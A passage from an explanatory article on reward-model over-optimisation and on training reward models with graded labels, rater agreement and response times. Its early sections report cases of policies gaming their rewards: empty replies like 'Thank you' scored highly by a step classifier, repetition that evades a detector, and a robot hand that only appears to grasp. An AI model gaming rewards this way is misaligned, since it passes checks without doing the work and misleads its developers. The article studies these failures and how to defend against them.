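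The experiments are from 2022 and used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation occurs across model sizes and training methods, including DPO, and can begin during the first pass through the training data.

Basing the reward on a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that an answer should meet, doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run on medical questions in which the gold score on a difficult test outside the training data peaked at 31.2% around step 240. Over the next 360 steps, the gold score declined while the proxy score rose to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

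#### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move given the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality, and each prompt makes a share p of the answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the average gain in quality can't exceed

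σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, and with a learned reward it may lower quality. The data must also grow enormously to raise the limit much. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

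The researchers tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score rose almost linearly with the square root of the logarithm of M, with an R² of 0.992. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, but the square root fitted better for the two larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added realistic randomness to the labels, which reversed a third of them.

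The bound shows why a KL limit should depend on the data as well as the model. But the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and a trained policy can produce answers that the starting model would almost never give.

### Scores for each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which gives the policy more opportunities to exploit it. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one as a binary classifier, using human labels of whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all the rewards that follow it. When the researchers did this, training collapsed at its 25th step. By the 80th, the policy's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

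The policy had learned to plan without solving, because planning steps reliably score well while an attempted solution risks a mistake. Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum, so that a solution scores only as high as its worst step. This fixes only part of the problem, as the following invented scores illustrate.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
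|---|---|---|---|
| A correct solution | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Ten steps of planning, no solution | 0.5 each | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Taking the minimum removes the incentive to add easy steps, just as rewarding changes in probability removes the incentive to linger. But it still favours a response that avoids every difficult step.

In the experiment with the minimum, the policy improved to an average of 49.3, slightly better than the 48.3 it reached when trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Around step 270, however, it began to exploit the classifier again, with responses such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The classifier scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow.

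Another failure came from the baseline that training subtracts from each response's reward. One version of the baseline penalised responses with many steps, so the policy learned to write everything as a single, very long step. The developer's change to the reward caused this, not the classifier.

Adding correct final answers for a tenth of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. But even an answer checker can reward the wrong behaviour. In another run, which combined the checker with doubled step rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers gave no reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

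### Defences and their limits

An ensemble of reward models can penalise outputs on which its members disagree. One common rule sets the reward to the average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose three classifiers give one output confidences of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, and another 0.50, 0.99 and 0.99. The averages are 0.80 and 0.83, so the average alone favours the second output. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 0.78 and 0.60, which favours the first. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested cautious rules of this kind in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. The rules reduced over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

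Ensembles can't remove errors that their members share, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that this is true even when the members had different pretraining. In the first example in this section, suppose each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging k models reduces the variance of the error to 0.5 + 0.5/k. When the system chooses from 100 outputs, the true gain is 1.77 with one model, 1.98 with five, and at most 2.05 with any number, compared with 2.51 for a perfect reward model. Penalising disagreement between members also discourages good outputs that are unusual.

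Bounded rewards limit the size of any single error. A reward of p, unlike the logit, can't have heavy-tailed errors, because it lies between 0 and 1. But a bound doesn't stop a policy from using a trick that scores 0.99 on every prompt, as in the earlier example. A bound can also hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that trades shares, where rare, enormous gains and losses matter most. If the developer maps its profits to a fixed range, the agent has little more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a merely bad one.

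The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's own outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the constants in their formula stay the same in each round. Splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds then adds

b × d × ln k

to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The estimate does not apply to the part of the error that behaves like independent noise, which retraining leaves unchanged in their analysis. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models improved, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for improvement.

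Fresh labels are most useful on outputs where a mistake would have serious consequences. Singh and colleagues, for example, asked about the highest-scoring states. To test calibration, a developer also needs labels on a random sample of the current policy's outputs.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead updates the reward model using the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes an answer. In a small comparison of 16 answers, the hidden states for the over-optimised apologies looked different from those for normal answers. This could help detect a change in behaviour sooner, but someone still has to decide whether the new behaviour is bad.

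### Overconfidence and the wrong reward

When a policy earns high rewards for poor outputs, a developer can ask people like those who labelled the training data to label a random sample of those outputs. If the classifier gives these outputs a probability of 0.99 but only 40% of the labels are positive, it is overconfident. A high score for "Thank you" as the answer to a mathematics problem is clearly overconfident, since no competent rater would call it a correct solution. Collecting new labels can help, as can using an ensemble whose members disagree about the output.

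If 99% of the labels are positive, the classifier is right to be confident, and the problem is what the labels measure. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a reward that counts every correction equally favours two spelling corrections over one correction of a dangerous medical error. A policy trained on that reward learns the wrong trade-off without exploiting any error in the classifier's confidence, and new labels of the same kind would support the same choice.

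The labels can also be wrong about the outcome. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The raters approved, so a classifier that predicted their approval was correct. More ratings from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake, but a second camera or a touch sensor might have exposed it.

Experiments with a gold reward model can't detect either problem because they treat the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the gap between the reward model and its labels, not the gap between the labels and what people want. A policy could therefore show no over-optimisation in such an experiment and still have learned to correct spelling at the expense of medical safety.

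## Training on graded labels, agreement and response times

More labels of the same kind can't correct a reward that doesn't reflect how much people care, but some datasets record more than which answer a rater chose. Raters may mark one answer as "slightly better" or "much better" than the other. Several people may judge the same pair, or the labelling software may log how long each decision took. Developers have tried all three as evidence of preference strength, alongside the stated payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected.

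### Margins, weights and soft labels

The standard Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison is −ln σ(g), where g is the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's score. Developers have modified it in three ways to include a graded label.

The first is a margin, which Meta's developers used in 2023 to train the reward models for Llama 2. Their loss was −ln σ(g − m), where g is the gap between the pair's scores and m is the margin, which is larger for stronger labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one set of margins that Meta tried, with 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A pair with a margin of 3 and a gap of 3 has the same loss as a pair with no margin and a gap of 0, so training pushes the scores further apart when the label is stronger.

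The second is a weight, m, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The loss is −m ln σ(g), where m is 3, 2 or 1 depending on the strength of the label. This has much the same effect as showing the model the strongly labelled pairs more often.

The third is a soft label, which replaces the certain choice with a probability p:

loss = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g)

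Typical values of p are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the same four labels.

Suppose 99% of raters call the corrected medical answer "much better" and the corrected spelling answer "slightly better", while the other 1% give the same grades to the wrong answers. The losses are then lowest at the following gaps.

| Loss | Medical gap | Spelling gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1 |
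| Margin of 3 or 1 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Weight of 3 or 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a medical correction is worth 500 times as much as a minor one. The margin and the soft label both give the medical correction the larger gap, but the developer's numbers determine how much larger, because the raters only said which label was stronger.

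The weight does not change the best gap, as in the earlier example of a 500-fold weight on the medical comparison. It does affect the gaps when something else keeps them small. With one label per pair and the earlier penalty of λm²/2 on the gap, setting λ to 0.1 gives gaps of 2.4 and 1.6, and setting it to 0.001 gives 6.2 and 5.2. The ratio between the gaps is 1.5 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second, so it again depends on the training recipe.

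*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer, which gives soft labels a clearer meaning. If the labels average out to the true share of people who prefer the answer, finer grades make training less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer an answer. A binary label is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.16. If raters can also call a tie, scored as 0.5, then 60% wins and 40% ties give the same average with a variance of 0.06.

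But this guideline turns the label into an estimate of choice frequency. A rater who follows it should give the medical and spelling corrections the same top label, since nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in each case. Vaguer wording such as "much better" at least lets raters express how much a correction matters.

### A matched comparison

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the losses on the same prompts and answers. Three to five raters judged most pairs on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. They dropped pairs where those three were far apart or averaged to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement on direction and strength, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.489 for the raw judgments to 0.878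 after this filtering. Much of that rise was inevitable because the filtering removed disagreements.

The filters also removed every pair on which the three judgments disagreed about which answer was better. The remaining pairs therefore contain almost no information about how often people would choose each answer, and nearly all their information about preference strength comes from the grades.

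The researchers trained reward models with 70 billion parameters, starting from either an ordinary chat model or a model already trained to predict raters' helpfulness scores for single answers. The table lists each reward model's score on RewardBench.

| Loss | From the chat model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

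The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weighted loss makes the best use of the grades. The gains of about one point are modest for a test with roughly 3,000 comparisons, where sampling error alone is around half a point per score. The gains also don't show whether the gaps between scores improved, because RewardBench only checks which answer scores higher.

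The choice of loss made even less difference for chatbots trained directly on the data with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of about three points.

The evidence that the grades themselves are meaningful is better. The raters also scored each answer's helpfulness separately, and the difference between the two scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. This shows that raters used the scales consistently, though the same people made both judgments in the same session.

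Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. According to Liu and colleagues, its developers treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded pairs with weaker labels.

### A model of how raters choose a grade

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people assign grades, so a developer has to guess the margins, weights or probabilities, and guess again if the scale changes. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method, to learn these numbers from the data.

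The method assumes that a rater perceives the score gap s plus random error, and picks a grade according to where this perceived gap falls among a set of thresholds. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the probability that the perceived gap falls below a threshold ζ is σ(ζ − s). The probability of a grade is the difference between these values at its upper and lower thresholds.

For example, if the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and the true gap is 1.5, then 18% of raters say "much better", 32% "better" and 23% "slightly better". Another 15% call the answers equal, and 12% prefer the other answer. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the recorded grades as likely as possible.

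Unlike the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the ordinal loss can be lowest at a finite gap when everyone makes the same choice. If everyone calls the corrected spelling "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, halfway between the thresholds for that grade. A medical correction that everyone calls "much better" gets a gap above 3. The method can therefore give the two corrections different gaps even when people choose each over its uncorrected version equally often.

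The top grade has no upper threshold, however, so raters may label a response "much better" whether it corrects a lethal dose or an error that is serious but not lethal. The model also assumes that every rater uses the same thresholds. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it assumes that raters' errors have the same distribution for poems as for programs.

Graded labels can also be separable, meaning that some setting of the model puts every training pair between the right thresholds. Multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 then always reduces the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on the squared thresholds to keep them finite. In their experiments, scores and thresholds kept growing without the penalty and stabilized with it.

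They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The main version of their ordinal method, which makes the thresholds symmetric around zero, had the highest overall score in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Margins, weights, soft labels or another version of the ordinal method scored highest in the other five.

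Their more informative test asked the reward model to predict the grade itself on 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2.

| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Weight, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% |

The three comparison methods did surprisingly badly. About 22% of pairs in the full dataset have an average grade of zero, and in another 33% one answer is rated "slightly better", so a model that always predicted "equal" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. Ordinal regression clearly beat that baseline, which is good evidence that it learned something about how raters grade answers. But it got 60.2% exactly right on the pairs used in training, so much of what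 it learned did not carry over to new pairs.

### A strength that varies across the dataset

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to learn about strength without any grades. DPO predicts each choice with σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much further training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than of the rejected one. The number β is normally the same for every comparison. MixDPO treats it as a random quantity that is larger when a preference is stronger, and minimises

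−ln E[σ(βΔ)]

where E is the average over a distribution of β. Training learns the shape of that distribution along with the policy.

The distribution of β describes the whole dataset, so the method can't identify which preferences are strong. Suppose β is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. A Δ of 4 then predicts a choice frequency of 94%, compared with 98% if β is always 1, and Δ has to reach about 6.6 to predict 98%. Every pair shares this new curve, so two corrections that people choose equally often still get the same Δ. A high β can also mean that a rater was careful rather than that they cared a lot.

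The method sometimes produced better chatbots. On PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 annotators, it raised a small model's win rate from 51.1% with DPO to 59.6% with one family of distributions and 62.3% with another. On Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, the second family lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%. The learned distribution was narrower on Anthropic's data than on PRISM. Imai and colleagues interpret its width as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset, but differences in how carefully people answered could also widen it.

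### What a response time can add

The drift-diffusion model explains why people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. It supposes that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The average speed of accumulation, called the drift, is proportional to the difference in utility. With thresholds at +1 and −1 and noise of a standard size, a drift of v gives

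- choice frequency = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))
- average decision time = tanh(v) / v

| Drift | How often the better option wins | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling a weak drift changes the choices more than the response times, but doubling a strong one halves the response time and barely changes the choices. Response times could therefore provide information about preference strength where choice frequencies barely change.

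Shen Li and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to preference-based bandits, in which a system repeatedly asks a person to compare options to find the best one. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, using response times improved performance, most of all when preferences were strong and the person nearly always made the same choice. The approach needs repeated questions or a fixed set of options, which preference datasets for chatbots seldom have.

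In the drift-diffusion model, a faster decision means a larger difference in utility. In practice, it can also mean an easier comparison. A rater can spot a spelling mistake beside a corrected copy in a second or two, but may need several minutes to work out which of two drug doses is safe. Ranking these preferences by response time would wrongly place the spelling correction above the safe dose. Kaufmann and colleagues list other influences on response time, including fatigue, text length and differences in speed between raters.

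### Ranking the comparisons

*ResponseRank* tries to get around differences between raters by comparing response times only within similar groups. It works with any signal of strength, not just time, and uses only the order of the signals. The steps are:

1. Group the comparisons so that the signal means roughly the same thing throughout a group. For response times, a group might contain one rater's judgments of texts of similar length.
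2. Write each comparison with the chosen answer first.
3. Rank the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest, for example from fastest to slowest, and add an artificial entry with a score of 0 at the bottom.
4. Have the reward model compute the score gap s for each comparison.
5. Adjust the model to make the ranking as likely as possible under the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top and picks each entry from those remaining with probability proportional to e^s.

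Suppose a group has three comparisons, and the model gives them gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5 from the strongest signal to the weakest. The probability of the ranking is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.18

If the model gave the gaps in the opposite order, the probability would be 0.03, so training would move the gaps towards the order of the signals. The loss also depends on which answer was chosen, because every comparison should rank above the artificial entry at 0. The loss therefore rises if the model scores a chosen answer below the rejected one. For a group with one comparison, the probability is e^s/(e^s + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can include comparisons that have no strength signal as groups of one.

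The method recovers utilities from a ranking of utility differences, as Suppes and Winet did with swaps. This works only if the signal ranks the differences correctly and the options are varied enough.

### Measuring the distances

To test whether a model has learned preference strength, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). Let u be the true utility, û the model's estimate, and X and X′ two items drawn at random. Then

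PDC = Corr(|u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)|)

This is the measure behind the earlier figure of 0.53 for Bradley-Terry training, with 1 as a perfect score.

Calibration error doesn't measure whether a model gets the relative sizes of preference gaps right. Suppose equal numbers of comparisons have true gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the better answer wins 62%, 73% and 88% of the time. A model that doubles every gap has a PDC of 1, because it gets the relative sizes exactly right, but its ECE is 12%. A model that always reports the average frequency, 74.5%, has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is the same for small and large gaps.

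The PDC ignores the direction of a preference, so a model that ranked everything backwards could also score 1. It therefore has to be used alongside a measure of accuracy. Computing it also requires the true utilities, which researchers know only in simulations.

### Simulated raters and real ones

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method in the simulation described earlier, where a small network learned from 50 comparisons. They simulated three kinds of rater: one that never made mistakes, one that made random mistakes, and one that followed the drift-diffusion model. They also divided the comparisons into five groups with different typical speeds. The table shows the average PDC over 100 runs.

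| Training method | No mistakes | Random mistakes | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| *ResponseRank* | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| *ResponseRank* without groups | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| *ResponseRank* with shuffled times | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

*ResponseRank* needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as Bradley-Terry training to match it. But it did worse than Bradley-Terry training when the researchers shuffled the times or ignored the differences in speed, so using a misleading signal was worse than using none. The simulated raters were faster, on average, when the utility gap was larger, so the experiment shows that the method can use such a signal but doesn't show that real raters provide one.

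For a test with real raters, the researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Strength signal | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |
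| The rater's stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Only training on agreement gave a clear improvement (3.0 points), and it matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Training on stated strength gave an improvement of 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that "slight" preferences outnumbered "clear" ones, which left a third of the comparisons with no partner to rank against.

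Ordering by response time worked no better than a random order. The recorded time included writing justifications and answering other questions, and it correlated much more strongly with the length of the texts (0.47) than with agreement (−0.08), even when the researchers compared times only within each rater. Simpler labelling tasks might give cleaner times, but these results don't support using response times from ordinary chatbot datasets.

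The agreement result also benefited from extra data, because it used four people's judgments of each pair while the Bradley-Terry model used one. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the Bradley-Terry model the same information, by using the agreement scores as soft labels in its loss, the model's score rose by only 0.5 points. Ranking therefore seems to have made better use of the agreement scores, though it remains unclear why.

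The researchers trained policies only in small simulated control tasks and used the true difference in reward as the strength signal. Policies generally did better with *ResponseRank*, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

### Better accuracy and recovered strength

A reward model can become more accurate without learning anything about strength. On new pairs from MultiPref, *ResponseRank* with a random order was right 72.2% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model 70.9%. The random order contained no information about preferences, so Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting. Training the Bradley-Terry model for two passes through the data instead of three raised its accuracy to 74.2%, slightly above the 73.9% that *ResponseRank* achieved with stated strength.

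Accuracy can also stay the same when the information about strength gets worse. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every grade in the training data one step up or down, which can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but never reverses a preference. Training on the shifted grades gave an average RewardBench score of 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original grades. The researchers reasonably present this as robustness to careless grading, since random shifts partly cancel over many similar pairs. But it also means that RewardBench scores are barely sensitive to damage to the grades.

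They also measure the score gap when a reward model prefers the wrong answer. This gap averaged 3.83 for a plain Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 for ordinal regression, which is 87% less. But the two models may use different scales, and the penalty on the thresholds tends to keep ordinal scores small. Halving all of a model's scores would halve its average gap without changing anything it had learned about relative strength. Dividing each model's errors by its typical score gap would have been fairer.

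Computing a PDC requires the true utilities, which nobody has for real data. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on a very large dataset and treating its scores as the true utilities when evaluating models trained on less data. This can show whether a method reaches the same score gaps with less data, but not that those gaps measure preference strength, because a Bradley-Terry model's gaps come from choice frequencies however much data it has.

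Agreement between raters has the same limitation, since it is the share of people who choose each answer. The score used with MultiPref is a hybrid. It counts each clear preference as 1, each slight preference as 0.5 and each tie as 0, subtracts preferences for the other answer, and divides by the number of raters. Three quite different results all give a score of 0.5:

- Four people slightly prefer the same answer.
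- Three people clearly prefer one answer and one clearly prefers the other.
- Two people clearly prefer one answer and two call it a tie.

If all four raters choose the corrected answer for both the medical error and the spelling mistake, the scores differ only if the raters state different strengths of preference. A clear preference for the medical correction would score 1, and a slight preference for the spelling correction would score 0.5. Kaufmann and colleagues tested stated strength separately and found that it added little to accuracy.
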